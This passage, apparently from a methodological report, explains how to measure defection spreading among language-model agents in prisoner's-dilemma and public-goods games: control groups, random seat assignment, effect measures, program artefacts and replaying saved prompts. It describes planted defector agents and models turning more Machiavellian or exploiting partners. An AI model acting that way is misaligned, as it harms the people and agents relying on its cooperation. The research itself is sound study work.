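Chang and colleagues did not test whether scores changed by different amounts in uniform and mixed groups. They tested the change from before to after the game separately for each type of group, then pointed to cases where it was significant in only one. But a significant change and a non-significant one can be almost the same size. For gpt-oss, agreement that the ends justify the means fell by 0.03 in uniform groups, a significant change, and by 0.02 in mixed groups, which was not significant. Chang and colleagues list this among the effects that made agents more antisocial, although the difference is only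 0.01. Llama's difference of 0.30 is much harder to dismiss, but it also needs a direct test that counts each game once.

It is also unclear which player caused the difference. In a mixed group, a malicious player and a benevolent player replace two default players. The subtraction understates the malicious player's influence if the benevolent player made the default player more cooperative, and overstates it if the benevolent player was easy to exploit and so made exploitation attractive. Groups with two default players and one malicious player would have isolated the malicious player's effect.

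Questionnaire answers may also be a poor measure of defection. A model that has just read a transcript full of betrayal may agree with more cynical statements without playing any differently, or it may defect more without changing its answers. Chang and colleagues don't compare the default player's moves in uniform and mixed groups, so their results are evidence that expressed attitudes changed, but only indirect evidence about defection.

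The rest of the experiment tested remedies in mixed groups. Repeating the system prompt before every reply made matters worse, with Machiavellianism rising by 0.38 for DeepSeek and 0.45 for Llama, perhaps because the player was repeatedly told that it was competitive. Chang and colleagues then added statements on traits for which the model had scored above 0.85 before the game, such as a belief in treating people kindly. With these reminders, Machiavellianism changed by −0.02 for DeepSeek and +0.04 for Llama. The added statements came from the same collection as the questions, so some of the improvement may reflect how the player answers questionnaires.

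### Which control group to use

The choice of control group determines how to interpret a difference between groups with and without a planted defector. If the defector occupies one of four seats, the researcher can create the control group by filling that seat with another agent, leaving it empty, or changing what the agents know about each other.

| Control | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
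| Four ordinary agents | The effect of a defector in place of an ordinary agent |
| Three ordinary agents and a scripted cooperator | The effect of a player that always defects in place of one that always cooperates |
| Three ordinary agents, no fourth player | The effect of the defector together with the effect of a larger group |
| One agent alone | Every effect of being in a group, together |
| Four ordinary agents that learn nothing about each other's moves | The effect of the defector together with all influence among ordinary agents |

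A group of four ordinary agents is the natural control for most studies because it shows what would have happened without the planted defector. Its main disadvantage is that ordinary agents sometimes start cascades of defection themselves, which reduces the difference between the two groups.

Putting a scripted cooperator in the control group narrows the comparison to the effect of defection itself. Ordinary agents may notice that a scripted player never varies its play or responds to anyone, and react to that whether it cooperates or defects. If both groups contain a scripted player, this reaction is the same in both.

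The two controls can give quite different results. Suppose ordinary agents defect in 35% of moves in groups with a planted defector, 20% in groups of four ordinary agents, and 12% in groups with a scripted cooperator. The planted defector then raises defection by 15 percentage points compared with an ordinary agent and by 23 compared with the cooperator. The 8-point difference is how much defection falls when an agent that always cooperates replaces an ordinary one. A study that used only the scripted cooperator would overstate how much a defector harms a normal group. Researchers should run both controls if they can.

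Leaving the planted defector's seat empty changes the game's payoffs. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.40 tokens to every player in a group of four, but 0.53 in a group of three. Contributors lose less per token in the smaller group, so they might cooperate more even if a fourth player would not have influenced them.

Group size can also matter when the payoffs stay the same. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words, gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers extracted each language model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes.

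For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the same favoured word more and more reliably as they grew:

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

With another pair, a Llama agent on its own preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. A researcher who used the single agent as the baseline would have expected the wrong result. The game rewards agreement and gives agents no incentive to exploit each other, so these percentages don't measure rates of defection. But Flint and colleagues argue that researchers can no longer assume, without testing, that group size is unimportant for cooperation or collusion.

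An agent playing alone is an even poorer baseline for a social dilemma, because it has nobody to exploit. At best, it can answer a question about what it would do if it had partners.

A standard control group has no planted defector, but it still includes any spread of defection among ordinary agents. Hiding the agents' moves from each other removes that spread. If ordinary agents defect in 20% of moves in standard control groups and 8% in groups with hidden moves, their influence on each other accounts for the 12-point difference.

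To remove this information, the program has to hide payoffs as well as moves, because players in a public goods game can work out the others' total contribution from their own payoff. The prompt then contains almost no history, and *The Memory Curse* found that agents without a history tend to defect. To avoid this, the program could show every agent the same invented record of cooperative play. The researcher could then compare agents that see a real history with agents that see an invented one of the same length.

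### Assigning groups and seats at random

In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed a two-stage method for experiments in which members of a group affect each other. The first stage randomly assigns each group a share of members to treat, and the second randomly selects which members receive the treatment. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (Xu and Forastiere, 2026) describes the method and applies it to a health programme in Honduras, where villages received different shares of the programme and the trial then assigned it to individual households.

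For AI agents, the experimenter sets how many planted defectors each group gets in the first stage, for example none, one or two, and which seats they take in the second. Comparing ordinary agents across groups with different numbers of defectors gives the spillover effect. Comparing planted and ordinary agents within a group shows whether the treatment worked.

Skipping the second stage and always putting the planted defector in seat 1 can bias the comparison when agents differ and the control average includes everyone. It does no harm if the agents are identical copies with interchangeable labels and the researcher compares seats 2 to 4 in both conditions. For example, if one agent defects in half of its moves and the other three in 10%, with no influence between them, the control average is 20%. If the planted defector always replaces the agent that defects most, the remaining ordinary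 agents average 10%, so the planted defector appears to have reduced their defection.

Assigning the planted defector to a random seat removes this error on average. With few groups, though, the defector may still replace the least cooperative agent more often than expected. It is safer to pair each group that has a planted defector with a control group, draw the defector's seat at random, and leave the same seat out of the control group's average. Both averages then cover the same three kinds of agent.

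Agents in these experiments often differ. The agents in the experiments by Chen and colleagues each have their own persona and occupy different positions in a network, and other studies mix models from several companies. A planted defector with ten partners can provoke more agents directly than one with four. If the defector is always placed in the best-connected position, the experiment measures the effect of a defector in that position rather than a typical defector's effect.

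The first stage should also fix the number of planted defectors in each group. Xu and Forastiere describe a common alternative in which each group member is treated independently with a given probability. This works in large villages but works badly in groups of four. If each agent has a 25% chance of becoming a planted defector, about 32% of groups will have none, 42% will have exactly one, and 26% will have two or more.

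Groups with two planted defectors can show whether the second adds much to the effect of the first, but they leave only two ordinary agents per group, so the averages are less precise. When the budget covers only a dozen runs, it is usually better to compare groups with no planted defector to groups with one, and have more groups in each condition.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Researchers can compare ordinary agents' defection rates in the two conditions in several ways. The *difference* is one rate minus the other, and the *ratio* is one rate divided by the other. To get the *odds ratio*, they convert each rate p into odds, p / (1 − p), the number of defections per cooperative move, and then divide one condition's odds by the other's.

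These measures disagree about which model in the study by Chen and colleagues showed more spread. Using the ordinary agents' estimated rates from above:

| | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Defection rate | 4.6% → 12.8% | 22.1% → 31.3% |
| Difference | 8.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Ratio of defection rates | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Odds ratio for defection | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Relative fall in cooperation | 8.6% | 11.8% |

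GLM-4.7 shows slightly more spread when measured by the difference, but GPT-5.5 shows about twice as much when measured by the ratio. The ranking by ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts defection or cooperation. GPT-5.5's defections almost tripled because they were rare to begin with, but its cooperation fell by a smaller fraction than GLM-4.7's. The odds ratio avoids this ambiguity because counting cooperation instead of defection only inverts it, from 3.0 to 1/3.0.

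Odds ratios, however, are easy to misread. When defection rises from 50% to 75%, the odds rise from 1 to 3, so the odds ratio is 3 even though agents defect only 1.5 times as often. Both the odds ratio and the ratio of defection rates are undefined when control groups never defect, because the calculation divides by zero. This may happen often in small experiments with cooperative models.

The difference in defection rates between groups with and without a planted defector is usually the best main result. It works even when the baseline rate is zero, and multiplying it by the number of moves gives the number of additional defections. But a 10-point difference can be a small or a large share of the baseline cooperation, and the difference alone doesn't show which. Researchers should choose their main measure before they see the data and report the rates in both conditions, so that readers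 can calculate the other measures.

Ratios can be especially misleading when their baselines come from different systems. To gauge influence among agents, *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) measures how far their answers depart from an even spread over all possible categories, then divides by the same quantity for isolated agents. The isolated baseline was about 0.018 in Liu's simulator and 0.31 for the language model DeepSeek-Chat, a 17-fold gap. A ratio of 1.4 would mean an increase of about 0.007 in the simulator and 0.12 in the language model. Liu notes the gap and advises readers to treat the simulator's ratios as qualitative when comparing them with real models.

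### Effects that the program creates

A correct subtraction still gives the wrong answer if the program treats the two conditions differently in a way the researcher has overlooked. Liu's simulator, for example, had such an error, which Liu found by checking for it.

In the simulator, agents appeared to influence one another more when they worked with images as well as text, but nearly all of this difference came from a module that added random noise and a systematic shift to every agent's answers in the image conditions. With the module on, the ratio averaged 0.84 for text and 1.40 for images. Liu switched the module off and reran the conditions with the same random seeds and everything else unchanged, and the average for images fell to 0.87.

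In a second, more direct test of the cause, Liu ran the image conditions with agents that couldn't communicate, so they couldn't influence each other. The ratio was still between 1.48 and 1.55 with the module on, and about 1 with it off. The original comparison was between communicating agents with images and isolated agents with text, so it combined two changes. When the isolated agents also had images, the result reversed, and communication lowered the ratio in all four image conditions, for example from 1.52 to 1.42.

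Liu later tested real images on GPT-4o-mini and reports a ratio of 1.72, compared with 1.02 for text. Liu takes this as support for the simulator's prediction. But Liu did the isolated runs with images only in the simulator, so the real images may have changed each agent's answers without any influence between agents. The exact values are also uncertain, because two tables in the preprint give different results for the same measure of similarity between pairs of agents.

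The tests with real models contain another effect of this kind. In their "communication" step, the program moves every agent's distribution of answers 30% of the way towards the group's average. Agents with five different personas became more alike, with a ratio of 0.88, but the averaging would have brought them closer together even if no model had read another agent's reply.

Programs that run cooperation games can create similar errors, for example by recording unreadable replies as defections. Chang and colleagues tell players in their prisoner's dilemma that the default move is to cooperate, so the program could instead record unreadable replies as cooperation that nobody chose. In games with messages, a scripted defector may stay silent while every other player talks, and the ordinary agents may respond to its silence.

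Researchers can adapt Liu's test with isolated agents to catch such errors. They run groups with a planted defector as usual, but the program shows the other agents a record in which that player cooperated, with payoffs to match, so they cannot know about the defection. If they still defect more than agents in control groups, and the difference is too large to be chance, something in the program is causing it.

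## Telling copying from retaliation, habit and shared causes

A spillover effect shows that a planted defector changed how ordinary agents play, but not why. An agent may defect to punish the defector, because it copies what others do, or because it sees that its own contribution can no longer achieve anything. Once it has defected for any of these reasons, it may simply keep repeating its last move.

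An agent's reason for defecting affects what happens next. An agent that only retaliates has no reason to keep defecting once the defector has gone, while an agent that copies defection may go on to defect against other partners. Agents can also defect together without influencing each other, for example because they all know it is the last round.

### Four conditional cooperation rates

A two-player round can end in four ways, and an agent may respond differently to each. Its *conditional cooperation rates* are how often it cooperates after each outcome. The labels below give the agent's last move first and its partner's second. The rates are invented.

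| Previous round | Label | Cooperation in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | CC | 0.9 |
| The agent cooperated, its partner defected | CD | 0.6 |
| The agent defected, its partner cooperated | DC | 0.3 |
| Both defected | DD | 0.1 |

*Reciprocity* is the difference that the partner's last move makes. If this agent cooperated itself, its rate is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 higher when the partner also cooperated. If it defected itself, its rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 higher. The average of the two is 0.25:

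reciprocity = ½ × [(CC − CD) + (DC − DD)] = ½ × (CC + DC − CD − DD)

*Persistence* is the difference that the agent's own last move makes. It is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 after the partner's cooperation and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 after the partner's defection, or 0.55 on average:

persistence = ½ × [(CC − DC) + (CD − DD)] = ½ × (CC + CD − DC − DD)

A common shortcut is to look only at the rounds in which the players' moves differed and to treat CD − DC as a measure of reciprocity. Han and colleagues point out that this is an error. If we subtract the first formula from the second, CC and DD cancel, which leaves

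persistence − reciprocity = CD − DC

In the example, the difference is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. A reciprocal agent without habits would cooperate more after DC than after CD, so the positive result wrongly suggests that this agent rewards defection. The agent punishes defection, but its habit has a larger effect on the result.

Persistence also makes a planted defector's effect larger. Over many rounds, the agent in the example settles at 75% cooperation against a partner that always cooperates and 20% against one that always defects. This gap of 55 percentage points is more than twice the reciprocity of 25 points, because the agent carries each reaction into later rounds. The gap equals the persistence here only by coincidence. An agent with the same reciprocity and no persistence would show a gap of 25 points. Two models with different spillover effects may therefore react equally strongly to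 a defection and differ only in how long the reaction lasts.

In larger groups, researchers can replace the partner's last move with the share of other agents who cooperated. In small experiments, some of the four outcomes may rarely occur. Twelve two-player games of ten rounds contain 216 moves that follow an earlier round. If each player independently defects in 10% of moves, only about two of the 216 follow mutual defection, far too few to estimate DD.

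### Why the agent's own last move matters

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and measured how often each one cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. These are some of the results:

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
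| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The models differ in how they respond to an opponent's moves. GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its opponent does, so a planted defector could hardly change its play. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to respond very strongly. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated somewhat more after its opponent defected, which Affonso calls anti-reciprocal.

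However, these rates don't account for the model's own last move, and they combine many kinds of opponent. One opponent was tit-for-tat, a program that copies the other player's previous move. Against it, an agent could look strongly reciprocal even if it ignored its opponent and repeated its own last move 90% of the time. Tit-for-tat's last move is always the agent's move from two rounds ago, so the agent would cooperate in 82% of cases after tit-for-tat had cooperated and in 18% after it had defected.

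This effect may account for some of the contrast in the table, but the table doesn't show how much. The estimates for the largest models are also imprecise because Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent only once for them. The reported totals are inconsistent, with more games in one part of the study (54,560) than in the whole study (51,906).

### Habit or fixed differences

Han and colleagues did separate the two influences in their prisoner's dilemma games. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

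| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 [0.23, 0.26] | 0.29 [0.27, 0.30] |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 [0.13, 0.16] | 0.28 [0.26, 0.29] |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 [0.15, 0.19] | 0.57 [0.56, 0.59] |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 [−0.11, −0.08] | 0.75 [0.74, 0.76] |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 [0.18, 0.20] | 0.69 [0.68, 0.70] |

Persistence is larger than reciprocity for all five models, though only narrowly for Claude. Four models cooperated more after their partner cooperated, and Qwen cooperated slightly less.

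Fixed differences between agents can produce high persistence even if the agents have no habits. If half of the agents always cooperate and the other half always defect, every agent repeats its last move, but that move doesn't influence its next one. The agents in this study did have fixed differences, because each had either a cooperative or a selfish persona.

Differences between personas could account for most of Qwen's persistence of 0.75. Qwen cooperated in 7% of its moves with one persona and 80% with the other. Suppose these were fixed probabilities in every round, regardless of earlier moves. Of the agents that had just cooperated, 74% would cooperate again, because most of them would have the more cooperative persona. Of those that had just defected, 20% would cooperate next. Persistence, the difference between these two rates, would be 0.54 without any habit. Calculating persistence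 separately for each persona would remove this source of error. Han and colleagues present the contrasts as descriptions of behaviour, not as causes.

There is better evidence of habit for Grok. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play a game in which six players, each with 40 units, try to prevent a catastrophe. In each of ten rounds, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, which takes an average of 2 per player per round, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose what they have left with a probability stated in the prompt.

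In one part of the experiment, a single model played with five scripted partners. Its first prompt was the same whatever script the partners followed, and no player had a persona. Grok opened with 4 units in 103 of 200 games and with 2 in the other 97. With partners who always gave 2, it gave an average total of 39.1 units when it opened with 4 and 20.0 when it opened with 2.

Identical prompts produced both openings, so which one Grok made was largely due to chance. The later difference therefore probably comes from Grok's own first move appearing in the history. The stated risk varied between games, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in Grok's totals, compared with 74% for the opening move.

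### The reflection problem

A correlation between two agents' moves does not by itself show that one influences the other. The economist Charles Manski explained why in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) and called the difficulty the *reflection problem*. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but knows nothing about mirrors, cannot tell from the movements which causes the other.

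Manski distinguished three reasons why members of a group behave alike. They may respond to each other's behaviour, which is the only one of the three that lets behaviour spread from one member to the next. They may respond to each other's characteristics, such as a partner's name or persona in the prompt. Or they may be similar and in a similar situation, so they would have behaved alike without ever meeting.

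The games by Han and colleagues illustrate the third reason. Grok cooperated in 27% of its moves at one payoff scale and 91% at another. Suppose a researcher pools the games from these two scales and the agents ignore all previous moves. A round of mutual cooperation probably comes from a game at the 91% scale, and the agent cooperates 86% of the time in the next round. A round of mutual defection probably comes from a game at the 27% scale, and the agent then cooperates 28% of the time. After a mixed round, the rate is 46% whichever player defected. The formulas then give a reciprocity of 0.29 and a persistence of 0.29, although the agents respond to neither player's moves. Han and colleagues also examined the contrasts within each combination of scale and language, which avoids this error.

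The round number can also be a shared cause. In the game by Huynh and colleagues, Qwen usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. It gave nothing in 93% of last-round decisions when the target depended on its contribution, and in the same share when the others' usual contributions would have been enough. When six Qwen agents play together, nearly all of them stop giving in the same round. They choose simultaneously, so none of them can be copying the others' final moves, even though the result looks like a very fast cascade.

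If agents almost always make the same move, their records cannot distinguish between explanations. Huynh and colleagues checked how many of each model's moves they could predict with simple rules:

| Model | Always give 2 | Repeat own last move | Copy the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89% | 94% | 91% |
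| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | 41% | 86% | 68% |

Copying predicts 95% of Gemini's moves, but a rule that ignores the other agents predicts 96%, so the 95% is weak evidence of copying. Only Grok varied its contributions enough to separate the rules clearly, and its own previous contribution predicted its next one much better than the other agents' average did.

The order of moves helps somewhat, since a move in round 5 cannot have caused one in round 4. But an agent's defection in round 4 may be a reaction to its partner's play in round 3, and a shared cause can affect every round. To find out who influenced whom, an experimenter has to change an agent's behaviour or the record of it.

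### Scripted partners

If a program makes the partner's moves and never reacts to the agent, influence can run in only one direction. Ideally, the program also chooses these moves at random:

1. Assign each run a defection rate for the partner, for example 20%, 50% or 80%.
2. Before the first round, draw all of the partner's moves at that rate.
3. Within runs that have the same rate, compare the agent's cooperation after the partner's cooperative moves and after its defections. This gives the immediate reaction.
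4. Compare the agent's average cooperation between runs with different rates. This gives the effect of the partner's whole record.

Suppose a partner defects half of the time, and agents cooperate in 70% of moves after the partner cooperates and 58% after it defects. The immediate reaction to a defection is then a drop of 12 percentage points. If average cooperation falls from 80% to 45% as the partner's defection rate rises from 20% to 80%, the partner's record as a whole lowers cooperation by 35 points. The reaction to the last move alone would explain only about 7 of those points (12 × 0.6), so the rest must come from persistence or from the agents' response to older moves.

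Huynh and colleagues used fixed scripts, so they could measure the effect of the whole record but not the immediate reaction. Five identical partners gave 0, 2 or 4 units in every round, and the researchers did not tell the model that the partners were scripted. The table shows the model's average total contribution over 50 games of each kind.

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 |
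|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave 6 to 13 units less beside partners who gave nothing, but they also gave less beside the most generous partners, where agents that copied their partners would have given more. The first two columns alone would suggest that defection had spread to these models.

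A better explanation for much of this is that contributing had become pointless. If five partners give nothing, the target is usually out of reach after round 6. From then on, Claude and Gemini gave only 0.1 and 0.2 units per game, respectively. Keeping units at that point isn't defection in the usual sense either, because it no longer harms the group.

By the time the target became impossible, Gemini had given 13.6 units, slightly more than the 12 it would have given at its usual 2 per round, so the loss of the target explains its entire drop. Claude had given only 7.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna 8.5. Both had cut their contributions while the target was still possible, perhaps in retaliation or imitation, or because they expected the group to fail.

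Qwen contributed much more when its partners contributed nothing, as if to make up for them, which is the opposite of defection spreading. Grok hardly adapted to its partners. Partner type explained 3% of the variation in its contributions, compared with 69% to 92% for the other four models.

Huynh and colleagues also tried scripted partners that were supposed to copy the group. Each one gave whichever of 0, 2 or 4 was closest to the previous average of the five other players. Four of those five were also scripted partners giving 2, so the tested model could move the average only to 1.6 or 2.4, and the script rounded both back to 2. These partners therefore behaved exactly like those that always gave 2. Before using a reactive script, researchers should check that a single agent's choices can change the script's response.

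Random variation in a real agent's first move is a weaker substitute for a script. When GPT-5.6 Luna played in the same groups as Grok, it gave 3.7 units less over the remaining rounds for each additional unit in Grok's average opening. The opening came first, so nothing in the game could have caused it. But Grok tends to repeat its opening, so GPT-5.6 Luna may have been responding to the later moves as well. Huynh and colleagues did not assign the openings, so they treat the result as an association.

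### Replaying a saved history

A language model's only record of the game is its prompt, so experimenters can put an agent back into exactly the same situation as often as they like and change one detail. This is impossible with human players.

1. Save the complete prompt that an ordinary agent received in some round, say round 6.
2. Make a copy in which one earlier move is different, for example a partner's cooperation in round 5 becomes a defection. Correct the payoffs and totals to match.
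3. Send each version to the model many times, in random order, with the same settings as in the game.
4. Subtract the cooperation rate for one version from the rate for the other.
5. Repeat this with saved prompts from other runs.

If the model cooperates in 84% of replies to the original prompt and 61% of replies to the altered copy, the single defection lowered its cooperation by 23 percentage points. No shared cause can explain the difference, because the two prompts are otherwise identical. More calls make the estimate more precise, but even with 500 replies, a result from one saved history may not hold for others.

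The choice of detail determines which explanation the replay tests:

| Change in the prompt | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The partner's last move | Reaction to the partner |
| The agent's own last move | Habit |
| A move in a game between two other agents | Copying without a personal loss |
| "Round 6 of 10" becomes "round 10 of 10" | Effect of the approaching end |

The third change separates copying from retaliation most directly. An agent that defects more after seeing one stranger exploit another has lost nothing and has nobody to punish. It may be copying the move, or it may now expect its own partner to defect. Asking the model in a separate call what it expects its partner to do can help distinguish the two, although its answer may not match how it plays. Huynh and colleagues found that several models correctly identified the more profitable strategy when asked but still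 contributed the same amount.

*The Memory Curse* used a coarser version of this method, replacing the whole history with an invented record of cooperation. Changing one move keeps the rest of the situation realistic, but the prompt must remain consistent. If the agent keeps private notes, an inserted defection may contradict an earlier note that the partner is reliable. Changing the agent's own move is especially awkward when the prompt also includes its reasons for the original move.

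A replay shows only the next decision. The effect may fade one round later, or it may grow as other agents respond to it.

### Comparing real groups with reshuffled ones

After an experiment is finished, researchers can still check whether agents in the same group behave more alike than agents who never met. For each round, they calculate how often two members of the same group made the same move, then do the same for pairs of agents from different groups in the same condition. If agents have different personas or models, the pairs from different groups should combine the same types of agent as the pairs within groups.

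Eight groups of four agents contain 48 pairs from the same group and 448 pairs from different groups. If pairs from the same group agree in 71% of cases and pairs from different groups agree in 58%, being in the same group accounts for 13 percentage points of agreement. The rest comes from the model, the prompt and the round number, which all groups share.

Qwen's behaviour in the last round shows why this is useful. If every agent independently gives nothing with a probability of 93%, two agents make the same choice in about 87% of cases, whether or not they are in the same group. The difference between group-mates and agents from different groups is zero, so the high agreement is not evidence of influence.

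The first round tests the method. Agents have not yet seen any moves, so members of the same group should agree no more often than agents from different groups, apart from chance. If they agree more often than chance would explain, the groups differ in something else, such as the model version or a detail in the prompt.

Researchers can also compare how often an agent's move matches a group-mate's move from the previous round with how often it matches the previous move of an agent from another group. This fits the game better, because agents respond to what they saw a round earlier. A difference in either version doesn't show who influenced whom. Two agents may agree because one copied the other, because both reacted to a third agent, or because something other than their moves affected the whole group. The 496 pairs also come from only eight groups, so treating them as 496 independent observations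 would be pseudoreplication.

### Whom the agents defect against

Retaliation and copying differ most visibly in their targets. An agent that retaliates defects against the partner that defected, while an agent that has copied defection may also defect against partners that have always cooperated, or against new partners in a later game.

In many experiments, agents cannot choose a target. A player that keeps its tokens in a public goods game harms the whole group, including those who contributed. In the networked prisoner's dilemma used by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, an agent makes one move that applies to all four of its neighbours, so to punish one it has to defect against the other three as well. A fall in cooperation in these games can't show whether agents meant to harm the partners who had cooperated.

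Experimenters can distinguish retaliation from copying by letting an agent choose a separate move for each partner. An ordinary agent plays two prisoner's dilemmas at once, one with partner X and one with partner Y. Y always cooperates, while X always defects in half of the runs and always cooperates in the other half. When X defects, the agent's extra defections against X are mostly retaliation or self-protection, but extra defections against Y show that X's behaviour has affected how the agent treats somebody else.

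This design is close to that of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents chose a move for each neighbour. Part of the rise in defection in that experiment came from ordinary agents defecting against each other, but some of these defections may still be retaliation. After meeting a planted defector, one agent may have defected against a neighbour that had not defected, and that neighbour may have defected in return. To separate copying from retaliation, researchers would have to count only defections against partners that had never defected against the agent.

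Researchers can also change the partners between rounds. In one condition of the study by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the network was rewired every round, so agents that responded to the previous round's defections did so against different neighbours. On a regular grid, average cooperation was 23.8% with changing neighbours and 29.1% with fixed ones. Neither condition had a planted defector, so the difference shows an effect of changing partners, not of spread. Researchers should also tell the agents that their partners are new, because otherwise an agent may retaliate against a new partner for a previous partner's defection.

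The hardest test is a later game. After a run with a planted defector, the researcher puts the ordinary agent in a new game with scripted cooperators and compares it with agents from control groups. The old history or notes have to stay in the prompt, or nothing can carry over. Studies of cheating test something similar by giving agents a new problem after those agents have seen others cheat.

Researchers use "contagion" for several of these effects. Bhadra and Schweinberger apply it to any effect of one unit's behaviour on another's, which includes retaliation. Ilami and Heydari use it for what agents pick up by observing past moves, and Chang and colleagues use it for changed answers to a questionnaire after a game. This report has so far used "spread" in a broad sense that also includes retaliation.

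In everyday use, "contagion" suggests something that passes from one agent to the next and stays with it. Defection against innocent or new partners is the clearest case. Retaliation that stops when the defector resumes cooperating is closer to a deterrent, and may protect cooperation in the group. Researchers who report contagion should therefore state whom the agents defected against and whether they continued after the original defector had left.

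### Similar averages, different rules

Researchers also learn little about individual behaviour from averages when they compare AI agents with people. The Llama 4 agents of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues came closest to the human results overall. On the regular grid, where each of 625 players had four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8% of their moves on average and the agents in 29.1%.

Individual cooperation rates varied much more among the people than among the agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. In the second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the agents varied almost as much as the people, with standard deviations of 14.8 points for the agents and 15.8 for the people. However, the agents' full range of individual rates in that network still matched the human data less closely than a simulation in which every player cooperated at random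 with the same probability.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then compared the agents' and humans' conditional cooperation rates, which are how often players cooperated given the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. They calculated these rates separately for players who had themselves cooperated and those who had defected. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' rates typically differed from the human ones by about 40 percentage points after their own cooperation and 24 points after their own defection. After defecting, the agents also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from humans. Twenty repetitions of the simulation gave similar curves, so the result did not come from one unusual run.

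Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the error after cooperation from 40 to 26 points, but did not correct the reversed response. The agents followed different rules from the human players, rather than the same rules more consistently, and happened to produce a similar average.

The explanation for declining cooperation among people, that they give slightly less than they expect from others, therefore may not apply to AI agents whose cooperation declines in the same way. A model that matches human averages in ordinary groups also may not react to a planted defector as people would, because that reaction depends on the conditional rates, where the Llama agents differed most from people.

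## Tracking a cascade through a group

Conditional cooperation rates describe only how an agent reacts to the round it has just seen. In a cascade, other agents then react to that reaction, so researchers also measure how far and how fast defection spreads through the group. All the usual measures work poorly in a group of four, because a planted defector can convert at most three others and every agent sees every move.

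| Measure | What it records | Problem in a group of four |
|---|---|---|
| Round of first defection | When an ordinary agent first defects | Ordinary agents also defect unprompted |
| Time until collapse | When cooperation falls below a chosen level | Three agents can only cooperate at 0, 33, 67 or 100% |
| Number converted | How many ordinary agents switch to defecting | It can't exceed three |
| Further defections per defector | How many agents each defector converts | Nobody can tell who converted whom |
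| Response to one, two or three defectors | How defection rises with the number of defectors | Each planted defector leaves one fewer agent to observe |

To count conversions, a researcher needs a rule for when an agent has converted. A single defection may be due to chance, so the rule might require three in a row. The researcher has to apply the same rule to control groups, where some agents will also meet it by chance.

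### The first defection

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, used the round of first defection to study five small open models. Each society had five agents running on the same model. Every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and repeated it in later episodes. For each agent and partner, the researchers recorded the round in which the agent first defected, or 11 if it never did.

The experiment used planted cooperators rather than planted defectors. In some societies, two of the five agents were prompted to keep cooperating and forgive occasional defections. If this behaviour spread, the other three should have started defecting later than agents in societies without planted cooperators.

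| Model | Change in round of first defection | Change in cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.34 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | +0.46 | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.03 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | −11.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.86 | −8.9 |

The first three models reason at length before they answer. As a group, they first defected 0.61 rounds later when planted cooperators were present, while the other two, Gemma and Llama, first defected 1.44 rounds earlier. Gemma accounts for all of the earlier defection. The timing of Llama's first defection did not change, although its cooperation fell by 11.5 points.

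The measure missed Llama's change because it ignores everything after the first defection. An agent that defects once in round 3 and then goes back to cooperating gets the same score as one that defects from round 3 onwards. Jung and colleagues warn that language models often defect intermittently, whereas people in these games tend to cooperate for a while and then switch for good.

Scoring agents that never defect as 11 also makes averages hard to interpret. If half the agents defect in round 1 and the other half never do, the average is 6, the same as if every agent had first defected in round 6. Reporting the share of ordinary agents that have not yet defected at each round is clearer.

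When a group includes a planted defector, its first defection always comes in round 1, so only the ordinary agents' first defections are informative. Interpreting these still requires a control, because ordinary agents can start defecting without being influenced by others. At an onset rate of 2% per agent per round, at least one of three ordinary agents would defect within ten rounds in 45% of groups even without such influence.

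### Time until cooperation collapses

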